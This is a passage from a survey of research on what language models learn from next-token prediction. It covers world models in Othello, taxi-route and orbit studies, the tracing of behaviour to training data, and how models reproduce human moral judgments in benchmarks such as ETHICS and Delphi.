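The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can fall by this amount only a limited number of times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, k of 50 and a permitted advantage of 0.1, the limit is about 216,000. Cao and Vempala therefore pick a starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes. With a probability of at least 90%, the next size up lowers the loss by less than this amount. The network size they need grows as a power of k and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

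If a small program can check a kind of reasoning, a model with low enough loss for its size must get that reasoning right about as often as the training text does. This would cover arithmetic, grammar and short logical steps. Few other results derive many skills from the next-token objective without assuming that the text has a particular structure.

The setting of this result still differs greatly from that of real language models. The proof is for recurrent networks, while most language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that the loss is averaged over the whole source of text, and doesn't establish how many documents a developer would need. The passages before each test come from real documents, so the theorem doesn't cover unusual prompts.

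The theorem shows that a fairly small network could pass the tests, but that network might take far too long to run. To compute one boosted probability, it goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion continuations of two tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten.

### What a limited learner can extract

A learner with unlimited computing power could ignore much of the structure in data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine which squares of a grid are filled at each step, and a powerful enough computer can predict the grid by applying them. A learner that cannot compute that many steps can predict better by noticing that certain shapes recur and move across the grid in regular ways, even though the rules don't describe these shapes.

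*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a model can learn more structure than the process that generated its data contains. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever that learner can't predict.

The area between the loss curve during training and the final loss gives a rough estimate of it. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 nats per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is a million nats. A file of random passwords has a high loss that never falls, so the area is zero. Highly repetitive text also has a small area, because a model learns it almost immediately. The area is large for data that a model keeps learning from for a long time.

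Epiplexity helps with the question that compression left open, because it separates the structure a model extracts from data from what stays unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a model can reuse extracted structure, such as an induction head, on unrelated data. They report that higher epiplexity is associated with better performance on new kinds of data, and that it helps explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. But they note that the measure doesn't show whether the extracted structure is relevant to a given task.

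### Where next-token prediction falls short

Efficient left-to-right models cannot generate some kinds of text, as the example of prime factors showed. A small program can test the factors by multiplying them, so a model would have to factor large numbers to pass. Cao and Vempala therefore think the long running times in their theorem are unavoidable for some kinds of text. The problem would disappear if the documents gave the factors first and the product last.

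In other cases a model could compute the answer but fails to learn how. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan used a simple planning task. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to look ahead to see which path leads to that endpoint. After that, each point has only one possible successor.

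During training, the model always has the correct earlier steps as context. It quickly learns to predict every later step by looking up the successor of the last point, leaving only the first step from which it could learn to plan. The models never learned to plan and picked a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. Models solved the task when the researchers had them write the path backwards from the endpoint, where every step has one possible successor.

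This failure does raise the loss. Guessing among five paths adds 1.61 nats on the first step, so the ideal predictor would plan ahead. Theorems about the lowest possible loss don't account for this kind of problem, because gradient descent may never find the solution they describe.

Prediction also affects how models do tasks with a single correct answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same for both. When the decoding is uncertain, a predictor will favour probable text, which usually helps but causes errors when the correct message is improbable. McCoy's group later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained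 to reason before answering, which scored much higher but still did better on likely sentences.

### Whether the order matters

The chain rule works in any order, so a model could learn the probability of a document by predicting it backwards. But Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, even though the total information is the same.

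Models can also learn to predict several tokens at once. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta added outputs to a transformer so that it predicted the next four tokens from each position. A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a similar model that predicted only the next token. Small models didn't benefit, and the gains were mostly in programming.

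Diffusion models go further and give up the fixed order. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Shen Nie and colleagues described in 2025, trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, from almost none to all. To write an answer, it starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Its training resembles BERT's, but varying the share of hidden tokens lets it generate whole passages.

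LLaDA did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, on a range of tests, including some with examples in the prompt. It was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at giving the line of a poem that comes before a given one. LLaDA and Llama 3 had different training data, so comparing them can't show which objective is better. But LLaDA's results show that a model can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained from left to right. Its training still rewards it for giving high probability to real text, so most of the explanations based on predicting varied text could apply to it too.

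## Whether models learn what text describes or only its surface, 2020–2026

Most text is about things outside the text, such as bears, streets and planets, which a language model has never encountered. Since 2020, critics have argued that a model trained only on text learns which words go together but nothing about what those words refer to. Others reply that people's words depend on the things they write about, so a model must learn something about those things to predict the words well.

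### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form from meaning in *Climbing towards NLU*. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Training text contains only form, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

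In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

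The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on trillions of tokens, many of them about bears and weapons. A model could give good advice by repeating what people have written, so a good answer from a chatbot is weak evidence for or against Bender and Koller's argument.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its most famous name. A stochastic parrot strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The paper was mostly about the risks of ever larger models, and it urged developers to choose and document their training text carefully. It also argued that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people automatically look for an intention behind fluent language. That may explain why a model's output seems meaningful, but it doesn't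 explain why the output is so often correct.

The usual reply is that predicting text can require modeling what caused it. Suppose a story mentions that Anna left her keys in a red box, and later that her brother carried the box to the attic. When Anna goes to fetch her keys, a model that tracks the box will give "attic" a high probability. A model that has learned only which words often follow "keys" will have a higher loss on that word. Researchers can test whether a network tracks the box, though tracking it still isn't learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

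### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran such a test with the game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as C5 and D6, with one token per square. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and its embeddings started out random, so it had no information about which squares were neighbours. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The researchers trained another network without any games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. It made illegal predictions only 0.02%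 of the time on sequences it had never seen, so it can't have memorized them.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. A linear probe got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A two-layer probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the same layer of an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06. The network's predictions matched the edited board rather than the list of moves it had received.

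*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so a black disc switches category every turn and no fixed direction corresponds to "black". Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. The researchers could also change a disc's colour in the network's representation by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

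The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, towards the end of a game, the network often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler rule.

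### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model knows the state of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

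The researchers therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should identify which continuations are possible after one sequence but not the other.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections, and each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and one on random routes. The table's last column gives the share of trips that still reached the destination when the researchers replaced about half of the model's turns with random legal ones.

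| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds location | Same situation recognized | Different situations told apart | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 97% |

The first model found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. But when researchers changed 1% of its turns, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, and changing 10% reduced it to 8%.

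Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets that had impossible orientations and would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the false streets.

The test of whether a model recognizes that two routes lead to the same situation is strict, because the model fails if even one tested continuation is above the probability threshold after one route and below it after the other. The random-route model failed half the time but still handled detours well, so a model's map can be inconsistent and still be good enough for most trips.

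Much seems to depend on the training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them has no examples of recovering from one. Li and colleagues' two Othello models differ in a similar way. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on tournament games failed. But the tournament model was trained on far fewer games, roughly 112,000 compared with 20 million, so the number of games may matter as much as their variety.

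General language models showed the same weakness. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three chairs when the clues fixed the arrangement. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it should have treated further clues the same way after either set, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this measure.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. The model predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly.

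They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between the bodies:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsensical, three of which ignored distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

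In these simulations, each planet moves on an ellipse around its sun, and the planets do not affect one another. A network can predict the next position by extending the ellipse, without calculating any force. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned the differences between boards that mattered for predicting the next move.

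They also ran a small test on three general models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. All three can state Newton's law, but they mostly failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

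In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the failure on the set-up. The transformer in the 2025 study had 7,000 tokens for each coordinate, and their embeddings were random at the start of training, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens, the embeddings represented space so roughly that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. This left the network without the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity.

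Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with continuous coordinates, added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited the length of the network's context. The network fitted ellipses when it had a long context, but when it was given only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and its activations came to represent Newton's forces.

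Their result shows that a general network can learn the forces from prediction. But the researchers chose the short context because they knew that the next position depends only on the last two. The network was also now predicting continuous coordinates instead of tokens. Both studies suggest that accurate predictions alone don't reveal which account of the world a network has learned.

### Looking for answers in the training text

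In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for models' answers in the training text, where the answers should appear if models only repeat what they have read. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. They studied two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining text.

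For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. Documents that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, and many demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code. The models seem to have learned procedures from these documents and applied them to new numbers. The estimates of influence are approximate, and the sample was a small part of the training text, so some of the missing answers may have been in the rest.

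Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models with a perfect record of their training text. For any passage x₁…xₖ in the text, the record gives each next token the probability

p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁…xₖ) = count(x₁…xₖ₊₁) / count(x₁…xₖ)

If a passage occurs 100 times in the training text and "the" follows it 30 times, "the" gets a probability of 30%. A network with unlimited capacity would reach the lowest possible loss on that text by reproducing these probabilities exactly. A record of these probabilities, unlike a network, has no prediction for a passage that isn't in the training text.

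Izzo tested the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and publicly available training data. He measured disagreement by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For about 20% of the passages, total variation was at most 0.0056. Many of these were standard bits of code or web-page markup that occur thousands of times and always continue the same way. The share would be different in ordinary text, because Izzo deliberately included many short, frequently repeated passages.

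The largest differences were mostly on passages that occur only once or twice in the training text. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once, so the token that followed has a probability of 1 in the record. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many tokens, which is sensible because the phrase could continue in many ways, but is not what a model that had simply memorized the text would do.

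The models were also inaccurate on some very common passages with many possible continuations. One piece of Java code that introduces a new variable name occurs 14,151 times, yet the difference was 0.79. The models are poor copies of their training text, partly because they generalize and partly because they fail to learn some frequencies even from thousands of examples. But agreement with the training text doesn't prove memorization, since a model that learned the right rule would often give the same probabilities. Izzo studied only single-token predictions on passages from the training text, so his results don't directly explain how models answer new questions.

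### A model trained on text from before 1931

Another way to test for memorization is to leave a whole subject out of the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents, court decisions and other text from before 1931, when modern computer programs did not yet exist.

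The researchers tested models of this kind on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The prompt contained a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, but they solved a few problems and slowly improved with scale.

Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign to a minus.

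Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since old books contain plenty of ciphers and arithmetic. But a model that copies the example with occasional small changes could also produce the minus sign by chance in 100 attempts. Induction heads could account for much of the copying. The result is better evidence that a model can pick up the form of an unfamiliar language from its prompt than that it can program.

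Some later text also got into the training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Possible sources include misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Such material is unlikely to contain much Python, but it makes any claim about what was missing from talkie's training data less certain.

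The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of compute. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in the scanned text. In separate experiments, training on uncleaned scans was 30% as efficient as training on human-transcribed text, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

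### Writers as part of the world

Text also depends on who wrote it. Suppose the seller of a used car, writing an advertisement, and a mechanic, reporting on the car to a buyer, each complete the sentence "I have driven the car, and the engine is". For simplicity, assume that the only possible next words are "sound" and "worn", and that each writer produces half of the texts.

| Prediction | "Sound" | "Worn" | Average loss (nats) |
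|---|---|---|---|
| For the seller | 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| For the mechanic | 30% | 70% | 0.611 |
| Without distinguishing them | 60% | 40% | 0.673 |

A model that distinguishes the two writers has an average loss of 0.468 nats on this word, 0.205 lower than one that doesn't. Both writers may believe the engine is worn, but the seller wants a good price and the mechanic wants to warn the buyer. If the seller believes the engine is fine, the same word reflects that belief instead. The writer's beliefs and aims also affect the rest of the text, such as whether it recommends a repair.

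A model usually has to infer the writer from the text. As in the Bayesian account of in-context learning, it can weight each possible writer by how well they fit the text so far. If the text contains a phrase that sellers use four times as often as mechanics, the probability that the writer is the seller rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of "sound" rises from 60% to 78%.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, generalized this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Each passage in a large corpus comes from someone with beliefs and goals, though the corpus as a whole doesn't express a single set of them because its writers contradict one another. Andreas argued that models sometimes infer a rough, partial version of a writer's beliefs and goals from the text, and that this affects their predictions. One of his examples was OpenAI's sentiment unit, which affected the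 tone of the reviews the network wrote.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, took a similar view of base models. It compared a model to a simulator that can produce many characters, and warned against attributing a character's beliefs or goals to the model itself. A base model given the start of a flat-earther's blog post will probably keep arguing that the earth is flat, but it will write that the earth is round if given the start of an astronomy textbook.

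*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives another example. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person would normally have chosen one object at the start, but the model only has to produce text that fits the conversation.

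The simulator view is a useful description of base models, but it doesn't establish how detailed their models of writers are. A model could predict the car advertisement from its style without representing anything as specific as a desire for money. The Othello and orbit experiments suggest that networks may ignore distinctions that don't help them predict. A seller who lies about the engine and one who is mistaken about it can write the same advertisement. Training rewards a model for telling them apart only when other text depends on the difference, such as a message in which the seller admits to a friend that the engine is worn.

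## Moral judgments learned from text, 2019–2025

Knowing which actions people usually condemn should help a model predict what they write. After "I stole money from my grandmother, and now I feel", "guilty" is a better guess than "proud". In 2019, researchers began to test whether models had learned such judgments from text. Almost all the models they tested are now obsolete, and scores from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

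### The Moral Choice Machine

Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues built the Moral Choice Machine in 2019. It uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector and gives similar vectors to sentences with related meanings. The researchers encoded a question q, such as "Should I kill people?", along with the answers "Yes, you should" (a) and "No, you should not" (b). They then calculated

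bias = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

A negative bias counts as disapproval. The researchers averaged the result over ten differently worded question-and-answer pairs. Because the method works on sentences, it can treat "kill people" and "kill time" differently, which a single vector for "kill" cannot do.

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) compared two encoders by correlating each verb's bias with its score on the word-association test that Caliskan and colleagues had used on word vectors. The correlation was 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 for Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further on labelled pairs of sentences. Nobody had rated the verbs, so this only compared one set of text statistics with another. The researchers had also picked the verbs with the most positive and most negative associations, which makes a high correlation easier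 to get.

### A moral direction in sentence vectors

The same group then looked for a single direction in the vectors that separates approved from condemned actions, and compared it with people's answers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues started with verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help". They put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the questions' Sentence-BERT vectors.

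Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They called this direction m. The moral score of any new phrase with vector u is

score = u · m

and the researchers divided all scores by the largest one, for "kill people", so that they run from −1 to 1.

Twenty-nine students and 234 online participants answered "yes" or "no" to 117 questions. The human score for each question ranged from −1, if everyone said no, to 1, if everyone said yes. The model's scores correlated with the students' at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79.

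| "Should I…" | Model | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| greet my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| kill time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| help old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| help a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| eat meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| have a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| kill people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The model's scores had the right sign for helping a thief and for killing time, where the verb alone would mislead, but its score for eating meat was badly wrong. The human scores have problems too. The score of −0.8 for killing people means that about a tenth of the online participants said they should do it, so some of them probably weren't reading the questions.

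The analysis used no labels, but the researchers had taken most of the verbs from the positive and negative ends of an earlier ranking, which supplied much of the information that labels would have. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component had either no correlation with people's answers or only a moderate one. Even with the selected verbs, it accounted for only 26% of the variation in the vectors. Sentence-BERT therefore contained information about approval, but approval was not the main way its vectors for ordinary verbs differed.

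As with a probe, finding the direction doesn't show that the network uses it. Schramowski and colleagues still found it useful for filtering GPT-2's output. When GPT-2 continued prompts that tended to lead to toxic text, they removed candidate words that would have made the text score below zero. This cut the share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%.

### The ETHICS benchmark

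"Should I" questions about short phrases cover little of moral judgment. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced a much larger test called ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts:

- Justice asks whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, or whether a person deserves what they are said to deserve.
- Deontology, the ethics of duties, asks whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable.
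- Virtue ethics asks which character traits a person in a short scene displays.
- Utilitarianism asks which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.
- Commonsense morality asks whether a narrator clearly should not have done something.

In one item from the deontology part, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" The reply "But the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse, while "But the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not.

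Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several relatives of BERT on thousands of labelled examples from each part, but gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage correct. The last column gives the average on a second set of questions, chosen to be hard for models that rely on superficial cues.

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense | Average | Hard average |
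|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 32.7 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 74.6 | 88.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 59.9 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

The first three parts look much harder than they are, because a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. Justice items come in groups of four, so if errors were independent, GPT-3's 15.2% would mean it got 62% of single items right, and ALBERT's 59.9% would mean 88%.

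GPT-3 did much worse on the ordinary questions than models hundreds of times smaller that had been trained on the task. But on the hard commonsense questions it scored 66.0%, while ALBERT fell to 59.0% and BERT-large to 51.1%, about chance. The smaller models must have learned some cues from the labelled examples that the hard questions lacked. The comparison may overstate GPT-3's advantage, because this method of choosing hard questions removes those that other models answer easily.

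GPT-3 had learned something about moral judgments from its training text, since a handful of examples can't teach a model which excuses are reasonable. The moral direction is further evidence that models learn such judgments from text, because without any training on ETHICS it correctly distinguished the more acceptable of two similar actions in 84% of 966 pairs from the commonsense part, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person.

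### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, collected 1.7 million moral judgments from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Many of the judgments are about situations described on Reddit and in an advice column. They used about 1.4 million of them to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to answer commonsense questions. The resulting model, Delphi, takes a description of an action and returns a short verdict.

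Delphi's verdicts could change sensibly with a few added words. It labeled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. On new examples from the same collection, its verdicts matched the human judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning.

The gap between Delphi and GPT-3 doesn't show that models need explicit moral teaching, though Jiang and colleagues concluded that they do. GPT-3 was a different model from the one they fine-tuned to make Delphi, so the gap can't be attributed to the moral judgments alone. Delphi had also seen over a million examples of how these particular annotators divide actions into good, bad and neutral. A model without that training could know that people frown on an action and still put it in the wrong category.

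### Whether an average verdict is ethics

The public sent Delphi's website more than four million queries, and some of the answers were biased or offensive. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that better accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. They objected to treating such a model's results as ethics, though they accepted that a good model might give roughly the same results as polling the people who supplied the judgments.

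They compared Delphi with a famous contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was nearly right. Weighing the ox could confirm the guess, but no measurement can show that the average moral opinion is correct. Most Americans once accepted views on slavery and homosexuality that most now reject, and prejudice against Roma people is still a majority view in parts of Europe. Societies change such views through argument, but people can't argue with an average or hold it responsible.

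Talat and colleagues also rejected the claim that Delphi only describes opinions. A survey can report that 60% of people approve of something and 40% don't, but Delphi returns a single verdict, such as "it's wrong", which readers will naturally take as a judgment on the action. Some of the verdicts weren't moral, such as the medical advice "It's bad" in response to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy.

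In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that their aim was strictly descriptive. They based their method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for shared patterns. They argued that because people disagree about general moral principles, scientists shouldn't choose principles for everyone and build them into a machine. They conceded that a model trained on popular judgments will inherit popular prejudices. Rawls later held that principles of justice and common opinion should correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues agreed that machines would need both.

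The reply works for the dataset but less well for Delphi. The dataset describes people's judgments, but Delphi turns them into a single verdict, which removes the disagreement that a description should include. The two sides disagree about what authority a model's predictions of common moral judgments should have, and neither side's argument counts against the finding that a model can learn to make those predictions.

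### What a correlation of averages hides

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported much higher agreement for GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model. They had it rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers discussed whether models could sometimes stand in for human participants in research.

A high correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's is easier to reach when the scenarios range from murder to kindness. Suppose half the scenarios are bad and half are good, and that both people and the model give the bad ones an average rating of −3 and the good ones an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. If the model's ratings are unrelated to people's within each half, the overall correlation is still 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A model could thus reach 0.9 by separating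 good from bad, without predicting better than chance which of two bad acts people consider worse. In this example, an overall correlation of 0.95 would require a correlation of only 0.5 within each half.

Averages also hide disagreement. On a scale from −4 to 4, an average of 0 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half strongly disapprove and half strongly approve. The average also depends on whom researchers ask. In the study of the moral direction, the students split evenly on eating meat, while about 90% of the online participants approved. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots' answers to a moral questionnaire didn't consistently match those of either liberals or conservatives.

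ETHICS deliberately avoids cases on which people disagree. For its longer scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only Reddit posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same five categories, also leaves out examples that split its annotators. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contested posts and tested whether models were less certain about them than about the clear ones. Three fine-tuned models had learned the common verdicts, but their certainty was a poor guide to which posts were contested. They scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

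Wording can matter as much as content. For the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, the researchers trained models to give each situation s a number U(s), by minimizing

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where s₁ is the situation that people found more pleasant and σ turns the difference into a probability. One of these models, RoBERTa-large, gave "My cup is half full" a value of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a value of −1.7. This implies an 87% probability that the first is more pleasant, although the cup is the same. The model also valued winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident for the narrator. Mistakes like these hardly affect an average over thousands of ordinary examples.

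Two further problems make it hard to attribute GPT-3.5's result to pretraining. GPT-3.5's training text could have included some of the published scenarios, or even the ratings. Its post-training also used people's judgments of which answers were better, which could have moved its moral ratings closer to human ratings. The evidence from GPT-3 is weaker, but it is easier to interpret because GPT-3 was a base model.

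### Deep values and shallow preferences

People can make the same choices for different reasons, so a model that predicts their choices may have learned the wrong reason. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models choices that a deep value and a shallow preference explained equally well. The deep value was one of 11, such as justice, avoiding harm or tradition. The shallow preference was for something like formal over informal language.

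In one case, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The user always picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the traits are paired differently, so that one tool avoids harm but always works the same way, and the other corrects past errors and adapts. The model has to predict which one the user will choose.

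Across nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, predictions followed the deep value only 30% of the time. Every model was below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the shallow features. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The rate also varied by value, from 51% for tradition to much lower for keeping promises and self-improvement.

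The number of examples made almost no difference. The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this, because each example fits both explanations and so doesn't change the odds between them. The test therefore measures which explanation a model favours from the start. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly describe it as a test of the tendencies models bring from their training. All nine models had been post-trained, so we can't tell from the result which stage of training produced the tendency.

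Models had trouble inferring from someone's choices that a value was the reason for them. They could match values to the options with high accuracy when the researchers stated which values were involved, so ignorance of the values doesn't seem to be the main problem.

The result is not as bad as a score below 50% makes it seem. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, since values and superficial features rarely go together perfectly in real life, and they accept that predicting a choice from superficial features is sometimes reasonable. They had people check that the options expressed the intended values but didn't test people on the main task, and someone who had seen a user choose adaptive software forty times might also expect the user to choose it again.

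## Whose opinions models reproduce, 2022–2026

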